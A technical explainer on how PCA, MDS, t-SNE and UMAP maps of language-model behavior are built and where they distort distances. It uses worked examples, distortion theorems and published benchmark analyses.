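# What t-SNE, UMAP and PCA maps of language-model behavior preserve and distort

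## What is a map of language-model behavior?

A map of language-model behavior, or model map, is a two-dimensional plot in which each point stands for one language model, a program trained to predict and write text. The position of each point depends on the model's behavior, such as the answers it gives, the probabilities it assigns to texts, or the options it picks when forced to choose. Models that behave alike should be close together on the map.

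Such maps supplement benchmark scores by showing how much models resemble one another. Two models with the same score may answer quite differently. A full table of resemblances soon becomes unreadable as models are added, since 1,018 models make more than half a million pairs. A plot fits all the models on one page but loses some accuracy, and how much it loses depends on how the researchers made it.

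### From behavior to a picture

To draw a model map, researchers first measure each model's behavior profile, a list of numbers describing its behavior on a fixed set of items such as test questions, texts or pairs of options. They then use the profiles to compute a distance matrix, a table of how much each pair of models differs. Finally, an algorithm reduces the profiles or the matrix to two coordinates per model. The profiles and the matrix together are the full space, as opposed to the two-dimensional map.

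Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, write these steps out for models that outsiders can study only through their answers. They put the same m prompts to every model, r times each. A text encoder, a separate neural network that turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers, converts each answer. Averaging over the r repeats gives model i a table Xᵢ with one row per prompt, and the distance between models i and j is

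D(i, j) = (1/m) · ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two tables. The last step turns D into coordinates.

Profiles can also come from text probabilities. For a map of 1,018 models, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses the log-probabilities that each model gives to 10,000 passages of just under 1,000 bytes on average. The models write nothing; they only score existing text. The researchers subtract from each value the model's own average, and then the average over all models for that passage. For the resulting vectors q, with N passages,

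‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N ≈ 2 · KL(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The approximation assumes that both models come close to the distribution that produced the passages.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) built profiles from embedded answers in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*. They collected one answer from each of 32 models to each of 10,000 prompts and encoded every answer as 4,096 numbers. Their main distance between two models is the distance between their answers to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts.

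Elicited preferences take one more step, because the profile is a list of utilities that must be fitted to the model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders. From many such choices they fitted a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more consistently the model picks that outcome over others.

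Most of these distances require every model to answer the same items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a distance that works even for two models with no prompts in common. It compares their answers to different prompts and weights each comparison by how similar the prompts are.

The usual methods for the final step are PCA, MDS, t-SNE and UMAP. PCA (principal component analysis) projects the profiles onto the directions in which the models vary most. MDS (multidimensional scaling) places the points so that distances on the map match the distance matrix as closely as possible. t-SNE places the points so that each stays close to its near neighbors, and gives little weight to large distances. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors in a weighted graph, then lays out the graph by pulling linked points together and applying a general repulsion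 between points.

The methods differ in what they preserve. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a 2025 review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, compared six methods, including these four, on four datasets. t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbors, while PCA and MDS gave the best correlation between distances on the map and distances in the full space. The data were encyclopedia paragraphs, two collections of cells and a set of human genomes, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

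### Why a flat map must distort

All four methods distort because a plane has too few dimensions to preserve the distances between many models. Suppose four models are all equally different from one another. Three of them can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the only point in the plane equally far from all three corners is the triangle's center, which is just 0.58 of the required distance from each.

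Other flat arrangements of four equally different models also distort some distances. Two equilateral triangles that share a side give five correct distances and a sixth that is 1.73 times its correct length. A square has four correct sides, but both diagonals are 1.41 times their correct length. From either drawing, a reader may conclude that some pairs differ more than others, though all pairs differ equally. Li and Mossel (2026) state in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that a space of d dimensions holds at most d + 1 equidistant points, so ten equally different models would need nine dimensions.

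Distances in real data are rarely exactly equal, but distances between long lists of numbers tend to be similar, as de Bodt and colleagues note, and two dimensions cannot reproduce them. Measured profiles of language models also spread over many dimensions. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, it takes 42 dimensions to capture 90% of the variation in the profiles.

Li and Mossel also prove a result that covers every projection method. They consider n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with n no larger than 2 to the power d, and any rule that maps those points to a bounded region of the plane. As n and d grow, almost every point lands very close on the map to another point that is at least 0.2 away on the sphere. The distance between the two on the map shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Language models are not random points, since many descend from one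 another, so the theorem does not give the error of any particular map. But when data do fill many dimensions, no projection algorithm can avoid this distortion.

### The six-model example

A hypothetical example shows the trade-offs a mapmaker has to make. Developers A and B each have three models. Two models are at distance 1 if they come from the same developer and at distance 2 if they come from different developers.

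| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix holds fifteen pairs, six within a developer and nine between developers. Placing points at exactly these distances requires five dimensions. A's models form an equilateral triangle, which takes up two dimensions. Each B model is equally far from A1, A2 and A3, so B's triangle must lie at right angles to A's, which takes up two more. If the triangles shared a center, models from different developers would be only 0.82 apart, so the centers must be 1.83 apart along a fifth dimension.

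The proofs in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) use matrices of the same form. They start from equidistant points and add a constant to the squared distance between every two points in different groups. In the six-model example, the squared distances start at 1 and the constant is 3.

A flat map can't place even one B model correctly, because the only point equally far from A1, A2 and A3 is the center of their triangle, which is 0.58 from each instead of 2. The mapmaker therefore has to choose which distances to distort. One possible map puts all three A models on one spot and all three B models on another, 2 units away. This keeps all nine distances between models from different developers correct but reduces the six between models from the same developer to zero.

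Another map shows both triangles at their true size, side by side with their bases on one line and their centers 2 apart. The six distances between models from the same developer are correct, but the nine between models from different developers, which are all equal in the matrix, range from 1 to 3. One A model appears as close to a B model as to the other A models.

### What "preserve" can mean

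Which of these maps is better depends on what the reader needs it to preserve. The strictest requirement is that every distance on the map equal its entry in the matrix, up to a common scale. No two-dimensional map of the six models meets this requirement.

A weaker requirement is that the map preserve the order of distances, so that a pair farther apart than another in the full space is also farther apart on the map. If the mapmaker moves the two triangles until their centers are 3 apart, the distances between developers range from 2 to 4. These distances are all equal in the full space, but each is still longer on the map than any distance within a developer, so no two distances that differ in the full space have switched order.

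That drawing also preserves near neighbors, since the two closest points to each model are its two siblings, as in the matrix. Preserving group membership is a weaker requirement. A map meets it if models from one developer sit together and apart from the rest, even if the map changes which models are nearest to each other within a large group.

A map can show neighbors and groups correctly without preserving density. If B's models were only 0.1 apart, as slight variants of one system might be, while A's stayed 1 apart, a map that preserves density would draw B's triangle with sides a tenth as long as A's. A map that drew both triangles the same size would lose this difference but could still show every neighbor and both groups correctly.

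A map can show the right neighbors and still greatly distort the gap between groups. Placing the centers 30 units apart without changing the triangles leaves neighbors, groups and density as correct as before. But models from different developers then appear about 30 times as far apart as siblings, while in the matrix they are only twice as far apart.

### Choices made before the map

The faults described so far are projection errors, where the map disagrees with the distance matrix. Anyone who has the matrix can find them by comparing it with the map. Other faults enter earlier, when researchers choose the prompts, the text encoder and the distance measure, because those choices affect the matrix itself. Changing the projection cannot fix these faults, since even a map that matched the matrix exactly would reproduce them.

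The effect of prompt choice is most obvious when the prompts have one standard answer. If the six models in the example were asked only to name the capital of France, all fifteen distances would be close to zero. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) measures this effect in a study that tries to detect copied system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, from the similarity of answers. The gap in similarity that could reveal a copy averaged 0.011 on questions where unrelated systems answered much alike (similarity above 0.85), and 0.199 on questions where their similarity was below 0.7.

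Helm and colleagues plotted the same models using two sets of prompts. They trained 50 variants of one model on questions and answers from an online forum, but included material on politics and government for only 25. For one plot, they used ten prompts relevant to that material. For the other, they used ten prompts chosen to be unrelated to this difference in training. Any behavior that the second set doesn't elicit is missing from the matrix, so no projection can restore it. They expect that nobody can tell in advance which kind of prompt will work better without prior knowledge of the models.

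Models often vary their answers to the same prompt, so *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) distinguishes between the matrix computed from sampled answers and the one that the models' true average answers would give. Sampling more answers to each prompt brings the first matrix closer to the second, but it does not make an uninformative prompt informative.

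*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares 50 prompts for eliciting preferences and finds that the choice of prompt can make a preference appear or disappear. Prompts phrased as commands also seemed to make the model favor whichever option came first. A profile built from one phrasing may therefore reflect how the model tends to answer that phrasing as well as what it prefers.

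The choice of text encoder appears to matter less, at least in the cases researchers have checked. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, switching among three encoders changed average detection performance by less than 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing answers by wording alone did worse when the two systems ran on different models, in one case scoring 0.772 compared with 0.893.

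The distance measure can change the map more. In a profile of raw benchmark scores, a test marked from 0 to 100 will dominate one marked from 0 to 1 unless someone rescales them. Averaging answers, as Helm and colleagues do, discards how much a model varies from one attempt to the next, so two models with the same average can look identical even if one varies much more.

Other differences depend on how researchers define "alike". When Qiao and colleagues compared answers prompt by prompt, 21 of their 32 models had a nearest neighbor from the same family. They also tried a measure, computed on a sample of 256 prompts, that ignores which answer belongs to which prompt and compares only how each model's answers are arranged relative to one another. With this measure, the count fell to 14 before any map was drawn.

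## What does a PCA map keep, and what does it lose?

PCA is the easiest of the four methods to check, because a formula determines each point's position and anyone with the profiles can recompute it. It also guarantees that two points are never farther apart on the map than their full profiles are, though they may be closer.

### How PCA places the models

PCA starts from a table with one row per model and one column per item, such as a test or a text. It first centers the table by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. A positive entry then means that the model scored above average on that item.

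Next comes the search for directions. A direction is a list of weights, one per item, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying each entry x in model i's centered profile by the weight for that item, and adding the results, gives the model's coordinate along the direction:

tᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₚxᵢₚ

PCA chooses the weights that give these coordinates the largest variance, which is their average squared value. These weights define the first direction. Each later direction is the one with the most variance among those at right angles to all earlier ones, and the process stops when no variance is left. In matrix terms, if X is the centered table for n models, the directions are the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n and the variances along them are its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on.

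The last step, projection, keeps the first two coordinates of each model and drops the rest. The share of variance on the map is (λ₁ + λ₂) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If a map holds 80% of the variance, the squared distances between all pairs of models on the map add up to 80% of their total in the full space. But the loss can be very uneven, so some pairs may keep nearly all of their distance and others none.

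The direction of an axis is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of all its weights gives a mirror image that fits equally well. So a model on the left of one map may appear on the right of another.

### Starting from distances

Researchers who have only a distance matrix can reach the same map through classical MDS. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, set out the calculation. They square every distance to get a matrix D₂, then compute

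S = −½ · H D₂ H

where multiplying by H on both sides makes every row and column average zero. The coordinates on each axis are an eigenvector of S, scaled so that its squared entries add up to the eigenvalue.

This works because S equals XXᵀ when the distances are Euclidean (the square root of the summed squared differences between two profiles). XXᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, so classical MDS on Euclidean distances gives the PCA map, except that some axes may be flipped.

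Metric MDS follows a different rule. It looks for the points that minimize the stress, the sum over all pairs of

(distance in the matrix − distance on the map)²

No formula gives the answer directly, so a program starts from a trial arrangement and improves it step by step. Different starting arrangements can produce different maps. A reader who sees only "MDS" in a caption can't tell which of the two rules placed the points.

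### The one-way guarantee

In the full space, the squared distance between two models is the sum of their squared coordinate differences along all the axes. A PCA map keeps two terms of that sum. The other terms can't be negative, so dropping them can shorten a distance but never lengthen it.

Two models that are 3 units apart on the map are therefore at least 3 units apart in the full space, so a wide gap on a PCA map is good evidence that they behave differently. Two models on the same spot may be any distance apart in the full space, because they may differ only along axes that the map leaves out. Closeness on the map is therefore weak evidence that they behave alike.

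The guarantee applies to Euclidean distances between the profiles as the researchers prepared them. It also requires both axes to keep their original units. Some programs rescale every axis to the same spread, which can make models farther apart on the map than their profiles are.

Classical MDS can also break the guarantee when no set of points has the distances in the matrix. Suppose model Y is at distance 1 from both X and Z, but X and Z are 3 apart. Classical MDS places X, Y and Z on a line at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, so Y appears 1.5 from each of the others, 50% farther than in the matrix.

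Metric MDS has no such guarantee, even for Euclidean distances. Unless its best map matches the distance matrix perfectly, the map places some pairs too far apart and others too close. If all the errors went in the same direction, shrinking or enlarging the whole map would improve the fit.

### The six models on a PCA map

In the six-model example, the eigenvalues of S are 5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing each by six gives the variances, so the first axis holds 5/7, or 71%, of the total variance. This axis separates the two developers and keeps the full distance between their centers.

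Each of the other four axes accounts for 7% of the variance, and together they describe the two triangles of sibling models. Because the four are tied, any of them, or any mixture of them, would serve equally well as the map's vertical axis, and the one a program returns is arbitrary.

Suppose PCA returns the direction that separates A1 from A2. The map then shows those two models at their true distance of 1, with A3 halfway between them and all three B models at the same point. A reader could conclude that B's models are identical while A's vary, though both developers' models follow the same pattern in the matrix. Another equally valid direction spreads out the B models and stacks the A models. A third puts A1 level with B1 and A2 level with B2, as if each pair shared some trait.

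Very small changes in the data determine which of these maps PCA produces. If A1 and A2 were 1.01 apart instead of 1, the vertical axis would run exactly from A1 to A2. If B1 and B2 were 1.01 apart instead, it would run from B1 to B2. The vertical axis in this example therefore has no meaning to interpret.

The map that puts the B models on one spot keeps 79% of the variance, even though it reduces three of the fifteen distances to zero. A reader needs the full list of eigenvalues to notice the problem. When the second eigenvalue is close to the third, the vertical axis could easily have pointed in a different direction.

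Metric MDS would rank the candidate maps differently. The PCA map with the B models on one spot has a stress of 3.66, while the earlier drawing of two true-size triangles with their centers 2 apart has a stress of 2.98.

### How scaling the items changes the axes

A test with widely spread scores dominates the axes of a PCA map, just as it dominates distances. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on one test and 2 points on another, uncorrelated test, the variances are 400 and 4, so the first axis is the first test and captures 99% of the total variance. If the researcher standardizes the scores, dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation, the variance is the same in every direction and PCA has no basis for choosing a first axis.

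Published analyses differ on whether to standardize scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) centers its scores but does not standardize them, since most already ran from 0 to 1. In its data, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, range from 0.27 to 0.89, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, range from 0.32 to 0.60. HellaSwag therefore has more influence on the axes than TruthfulQA.

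Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, standardized the test scores, which gives every test the same variance. But if all models score nearly alike on a test, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, and standardizing makes them count as much as real differences on other tests.

Grouping items can change the result further. *Messier* (2026) analyzes a collection of benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. With the benchmarks pooled into five groups, such as programming and enterprise workflows, the first axis accounted for 54.8% of the variance across 55 models. When the study instead ranked the models within each individual benchmark and standardized the ranks, the first axis accounted for only 25.0–33.5%, depending on how many models each benchmark had to cover. Pooling probably averages out much of what is particular to each benchmark,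 so a share of variance is hard to interpret without knowing what went into the table.

### When overall capability takes over the first axis

If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the direction of greatest variance has positive weights on every test. The map's horizontal axis then roughly ranks models by their average score.

*BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the first PCA axis and the share of problems each model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The map's horizontal axis therefore adds almost nothing to a ranking of the models by that share.

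Ruan and colleagues found a similar axis in an earlier generation of models. They applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first axis accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family, position on the first axis rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so the axis largely measured scale.

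More recent models show the same pattern. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of frontier models, the first axis captured 79.4% of the variance, and using ranks instead of raw scores raised that share. Epoch AI's 2025 post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a PCA of the scores behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first axis captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

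| Analysis | Data | Share of the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90.0% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | frontier models, several benchmarks | 79.4% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 on | about half |
| *Messier* | 55 models, 5 groups of benchmarks | 54.8% |
| *BenchScope* | single tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 50.5% |
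| *BenchScope* | single tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming test | 16.5% |

These shares are not directly comparable. With five standardized benchmarks, the first axis holds at least 20% of the variance even if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, while with a thousand tasks the minimum is 0.1%.

The choice of models matters too. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. To measure this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first axis's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore accounted for part of that share, but models that were good for their date on one benchmark still tended to be good on the others. A single unusual model can also strongly affect PCA. Leaving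 out DeepSeek V3 rotated Krakauer's first axis by 5.6 degrees.

PCA describes how scores vary together but doesn't explain why, so a dominant first axis does not show that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two explanations that would produce nearly the same scores. One is that a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. The other is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want all of them.

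### What the second axis means

When the horizontal axis measures capability, differences in character between equally capable models can appear only on the vertical axis. That axis usually explains much less of the variance. It explained 6.6% in Krakauer's analysis and 3.8% in the BigCodeBench analysis in *BenchScope*. A plot that draws both axes at the same length hides this difference.

Epoch AI nicknamed its second axis "Claudiness". The axis gave positive weights to tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI. The evidence for a separate axis was borderline, though the pattern is plausible because Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in the table with estimates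 based on similar entries, which can strengthen existing patterns.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses essentially the same data, cites the result more confidently. It describes two components that explain most of the variance and does not repeat the warning about the second component.

Parallel analysis is the usual test for whether an axis is larger than chance. Researchers shuffle each column of the table separately, which destroys any relation between the tests, then rerun the PCA. They repeat this many times and keep an axis only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all those from the shuffled tables. Krakauer did this with 10,000 shuffles. His second eigenvalue was 0.35, far below the threshold of 1.48.

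That result is weaker evidence against a second axis than it looks. The eigenvalues of five standardized tests add up to 5, and the first was 4.5. The second could therefore be at most about 0.5, which is too small to be detected by this criterion even if the axis is real.

Comparing studies is more informative, and their second axes don't match. Ruan and colleagues call theirs "reasoning" and find that it emphasizes both mathematics and coding. Krakauer's separates school mathematics and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Epoch AI's contrasts agent tasks with vision and mathematics. Some of this disagreement must come from the different tests and models, but a name that fits one map's second axis may not fit another's, whether the items are test questions or political statements.

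*BenchScope* split the models into halves to test whether the axes were repeatable. Only the first two axes appeared in both halves, and the later ones depended on which models were included. Evidence independent of the scores also supported the second axis on BigCodeBench, which separated models that their developers described as built for coding from general-purpose models.

### How one gradient becomes an arch

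A second axis can be large and still add nothing. Imagine five models and four questions of rising difficulty. The weakest model answers none of them, the next answers only the easiest, and so on up to the strongest, which answers all four. The models differ in ability and in nothing else. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, PCA gives these coordinates:

| Questions answered | First axis | Second axis |
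|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.97 | −0.44 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −0.44 |

The points form an arch. The second axis accounts for 18% of the variance, but it doesn't represent a quality that the middle model has and the weakest and strongest both lack.

The arch appears because the Euclidean distance between two models is the square root of the number of questions on which they differ. Neighboring models differ on one question and are 1 apart. The weakest and strongest differ on four questions but are only 2 apart. The middle model differs from each of them on two questions, so it is 1.41 from both. These three models form a right triangle, so the middle one can't lie on the line between the other two.

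Diaconis and colleagues studied the same effect in US House of Representatives votes from 2005. They measured the distance between each pair of 401 members by how often the two disagreed over 669 votes, then transformed the distances so that large ones leveled off. Classical MDS in three dimensions produced two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA applied directly to the votes gave a similar picture.

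To explain the shape, they placed imaginary legislators at equal intervals on a line from left to right. If MDS receives the exact distances between them, it returns the line. If only the distances between near neighbors are accurate and the larger ones level off, the first axis rises steadily along the line while the second rises and then falls, or the reverse. Plotted against each other, the two axes form a horseshoe.

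The order of points along such a curve can still be informative. In the House data, it agreed fairly well with a lobby group's ratings of how liberal each member was. It also separated some members with the same rating. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, each took the liberal side on 3 of the group's 20 chosen votes, but never on the same ones, and they were far apart in the order.

As with the six models, a two-axis map could spread out one party's horseshoe and flatten the other's, even though both parties vary about equally. In the mathematical model with two separate groups, the first axis divides the groups, the second orders the members of one group, and the third orders the members of the other. The second and third axes have equal eigenvalues in the model. In the real votes, their eigenvalues were nearly equal, at 0.0076 and 0.0063, compared with 0.13 for the first axis.

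## How do t-SNE and UMAP decide where to put each model?

t-SNE and UMAP both convert distances into weights that are large for near neighbors and close to zero for everything else. They then move points around the plane until closeness on the map roughly agrees with those weights. No formula gives the final positions, so the layout also depends on where the points start, which matters most for the arrangement of whole groups.

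The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no meaning. A PCA axis comes with a list of weights on tests or texts, but a UMAP axis has no equivalent (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018). Neither does a t-SNE axis, since a t-SNE map fits equally well after any rotation.

### How t-SNE turns distances into affinities

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. The first step gives each model a bandwidth σᵢ, which sets how far its neighborhood reaches. Model i then divides a total of 1 among all the other models:

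p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j in the full space, and the sum runs over every model k except i. The share p(j|i) is i's affinity for j. It falls quickly with distance, so a model four bandwidths away gets about 1/1,800 of the affinity of a model one bandwidth away.

The user doesn't choose the bandwidths directly. Instead, the user picks one perplexity for the whole map, and the program searches for the σᵢ that gives each model that perplexity, defined as

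perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) · log₂ p(j|i)

If a model's affinity is split evenly among five others and is zero for the rest, its perplexity is 5, so the perplexity setting is a rough count of neighbors. A model in a crowded region usually gets a small bandwidth, because it has enough neighbors close by, and an isolated model gets a large one.

In the six-model example, A1 has two siblings at distance 1 and three B models at distance 2. A perplexity of 3 requires a bandwidth of 0.78 for A1. With that bandwidth, A1's affinity is 0.44 for each sibling and 0.04 for each B model. The B models are twice as far away as the siblings, but each has less than one-eleventh of a sibling's affinity.

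The next step makes the affinities symmetric. With n models,

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

and these values add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. Averaging the two directions ensures that every model keeps some tie to the others. A remote model still hands out its own full share, even if no other model gives it any affinity in return.

### How t-SNE places the points

Each trial map has affinities of its own, which t-SNE computes from the map positions y with a different curve:

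qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The sum in the denominator runs over all ordered pairs. The curve is a t-distribution, which gives the method the "t" in its name. It has a heavy tail, so it falls much more slowly than the bell curve used in the full space. At a map distance of 3 it still has a tenth of its peak height, while exp(−distance²) has about a ten-thousandth. Two points must therefore sit farther apart to reach a given low affinity than they would with a bell curve. This relieves crowding, which occurs because a plane has too little room for every moderately distant neighbor.

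t-SNE then looks for the positions that minimize the KL divergence between the two sets of affinities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Because the logarithm is multiplied by pᵢⱼ, the penalty is larger for separating two near neighbors than for putting two unrelated models close together. Near neighbors have a large pᵢⱼ, so their term grows quickly as the map moves them apart. Unrelated models have a pᵢⱼ of almost zero, so their own term stays almost zero even when the map puts them side by side. That error is penalized only indirectly, because the map affinities must add up to 1 and a higher affinity for one pair leaves less for the others.

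Gradient descent does the minimizing. At each step, the program moves every point a little in the direction that reduces the objective fastest. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, split this movement into attraction and repulsion. Point i moves by an amount proportional to

Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) · (yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

If pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, the two points are too far apart for their affinity, so i moves toward j. If qᵢⱼ is larger, i moves away from j.

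Most programs also begin with early exaggeration, a phase in which they multiply every pᵢⱼ by a constant. The original version used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and a later standard version used 12 for the first 250. The extra attraction draws neighbors into tight clumps that can still move past one another easily. Linderman and Steinerberger prove that if the data have well-separated groups, this phase shrinks each group toward a small ball. When they ran t-SNE on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, nearly all of the grouping happened during early exaggeration, and the later steps mostly rearranged the points.

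They also show that, with suitable settings, the early phase of t-SNE approximates spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups in a network of similarities. They warn that using one method to confirm the other is therefore risky. If researchers group language models by spectral clustering and the same groups appear on a t-SNE map, the map is not independent evidence for those groups.

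### What perplexity does to the six models

The six-model example can be solved exactly. The objective is zero when every map affinity equals its counterpart in the full space. A flat map can achieve this here by putting all three A models on one spot and all three B models on another, with a gap that makes the map affinity between developers match the value in the table of affinities. At perplexity 3 the gap is 3.2 units, where one unit is the distance at which the heavy-tailed curve falls to half its height. If the map used the curve exp(−distance²) instead, the gap would be only 1.6 units.

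Other perplexities give other gaps, though the distance matrix stays the same:

| Perplexity | Affinity for each sibling | Affinity for each model of the other developer | Gap on the best map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

With six models, the highest possible perplexity is 5. At that setting, t-SNE assigns the same affinity to every pair of models, and the best map puts all six on a single spot. The two developers' models, which are far apart on the first map, can't be distinguished on this one.

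The original t-SNE paper recommends perplexities between 5 and 50 and describes the method as fairly robust to the choice. That advice suits datasets with thousands of points better than small panels of language models. With 32 models, perplexity cannot exceed 31. At 30, a common default, t-SNE spreads each model's affinity fairly evenly over the rest of the panel, so the map has little information about which models are near each other.

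Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) show a related failure in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. They ran t-SNE on two well-separated groups of points. At perplexities from 5 to 50, the map showed two groups, though their shapes varied. At 100, too high for the number of points, the groups merged. When they stopped the program early, after 10 to 120 steps, they got pinched shapes that looked like lines or single points. In their experience, a pinched map usually means the program needed more steps.

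### How UMAP builds its graph

UMAP begins by finding the k nearest neighbors of each model, where k is the setting called n_neighbors. It ignores all other distances from that model. For each neighbor j of model i, it computes a weight

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbor. Subtracting ρᵢ gives the nearest neighbor a weight of 1, however far away it is. The program then chooses σᵢ so that the weights of the k neighbors add up to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbors.

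UMAP scales distances separately around each point because McInnes and colleagues assume that the points lie evenly on some curved surface. Under this assumption, regions look crowded or sparse only because ordinary distance is the wrong measure for that surface. They concede that real data rarely fit this assumption.

The two rulers at either end of a pair may disagree, so the weights a = w(i→j) and b = w(j→i) can differ. UMAP combines them as

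wᵢⱼ = a + b − ab

The combined weight, a + b − ab, would be the probability that at least one of two independent links exists if a and b were the probabilities of each link. In the resulting weighted graph, most pairs of models have no edge if k is small relative to the number of models.

For the six models, k determines whether the graph connects the developers. With k = 2, each model's only neighbors are its two siblings, so the graph is two separate triangles and would be the same whether A and B were 2 apart or 200. Raising k to 3 or 4 adds neighbors from the other developer, but the siblings' weights already use up the total of log₂ k, so the new edges have almost no weight. At k = 5, each link between developers has a weight of 0.11 in either direction and 0.20 after combining, compared with 1 between siblings.

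### How UMAP lays out the graph

UMAP usually starts from a spectral layout, which takes each point's coordinates from eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. It then goes through the edges many times. In each round, it selects each edge with a probability equal to the edge's weight and pulls the endpoints of the selected edges together. After each pull, it pushes one of the endpoints away from a few randomly chosen points, five by default. Sampling these points takes less time than computing repulsion for every pair.

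The strength of these forces depends on the similarity of two points on the map,

vᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a·‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ)

where a and b are now two constants that control the shape of the curve. The program fits them to the setting min_dist, so that similarity stays near 1 up to a map distance of min_dist and then declines. A low min_dist lets points pack tightly, and a high one forces them apart.

McInnes and colleagues call min_dist an essentially aesthetic setting, so the density of a group on a UMAP map is partly a choice about appearance. They describe n_neighbors as a trade-off between fine detail and the overall picture. Small values capture the detail but tend to break the data into many disconnected pieces, while large values average the detail away.

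### The objective UMAP actually follows

According to the original paper, UMAP is meant to produce a map whose similarities v match the graph weights w. The stated objective attracts each pair with weight w and repels it with weight 1 − w, so the best value of v is w. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) shows that random sampling changes this objective.

Their reasoning starts from how often a point gets pushed. Let sᵢ be the sum of the weights of i's edges. In each round, the program selects about sᵢ edges starting at i and draws m random points for each of them. Any particular point j among the n points will turn up about sᵢm/n times. Averaged over both ends of the pair, the weight on repulsion is

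r = (sᵢ + sⱼ)·m / 2n

rather than 1 − w. With this weight, the best map similarity is no longer w but

v* = w / (w + r)

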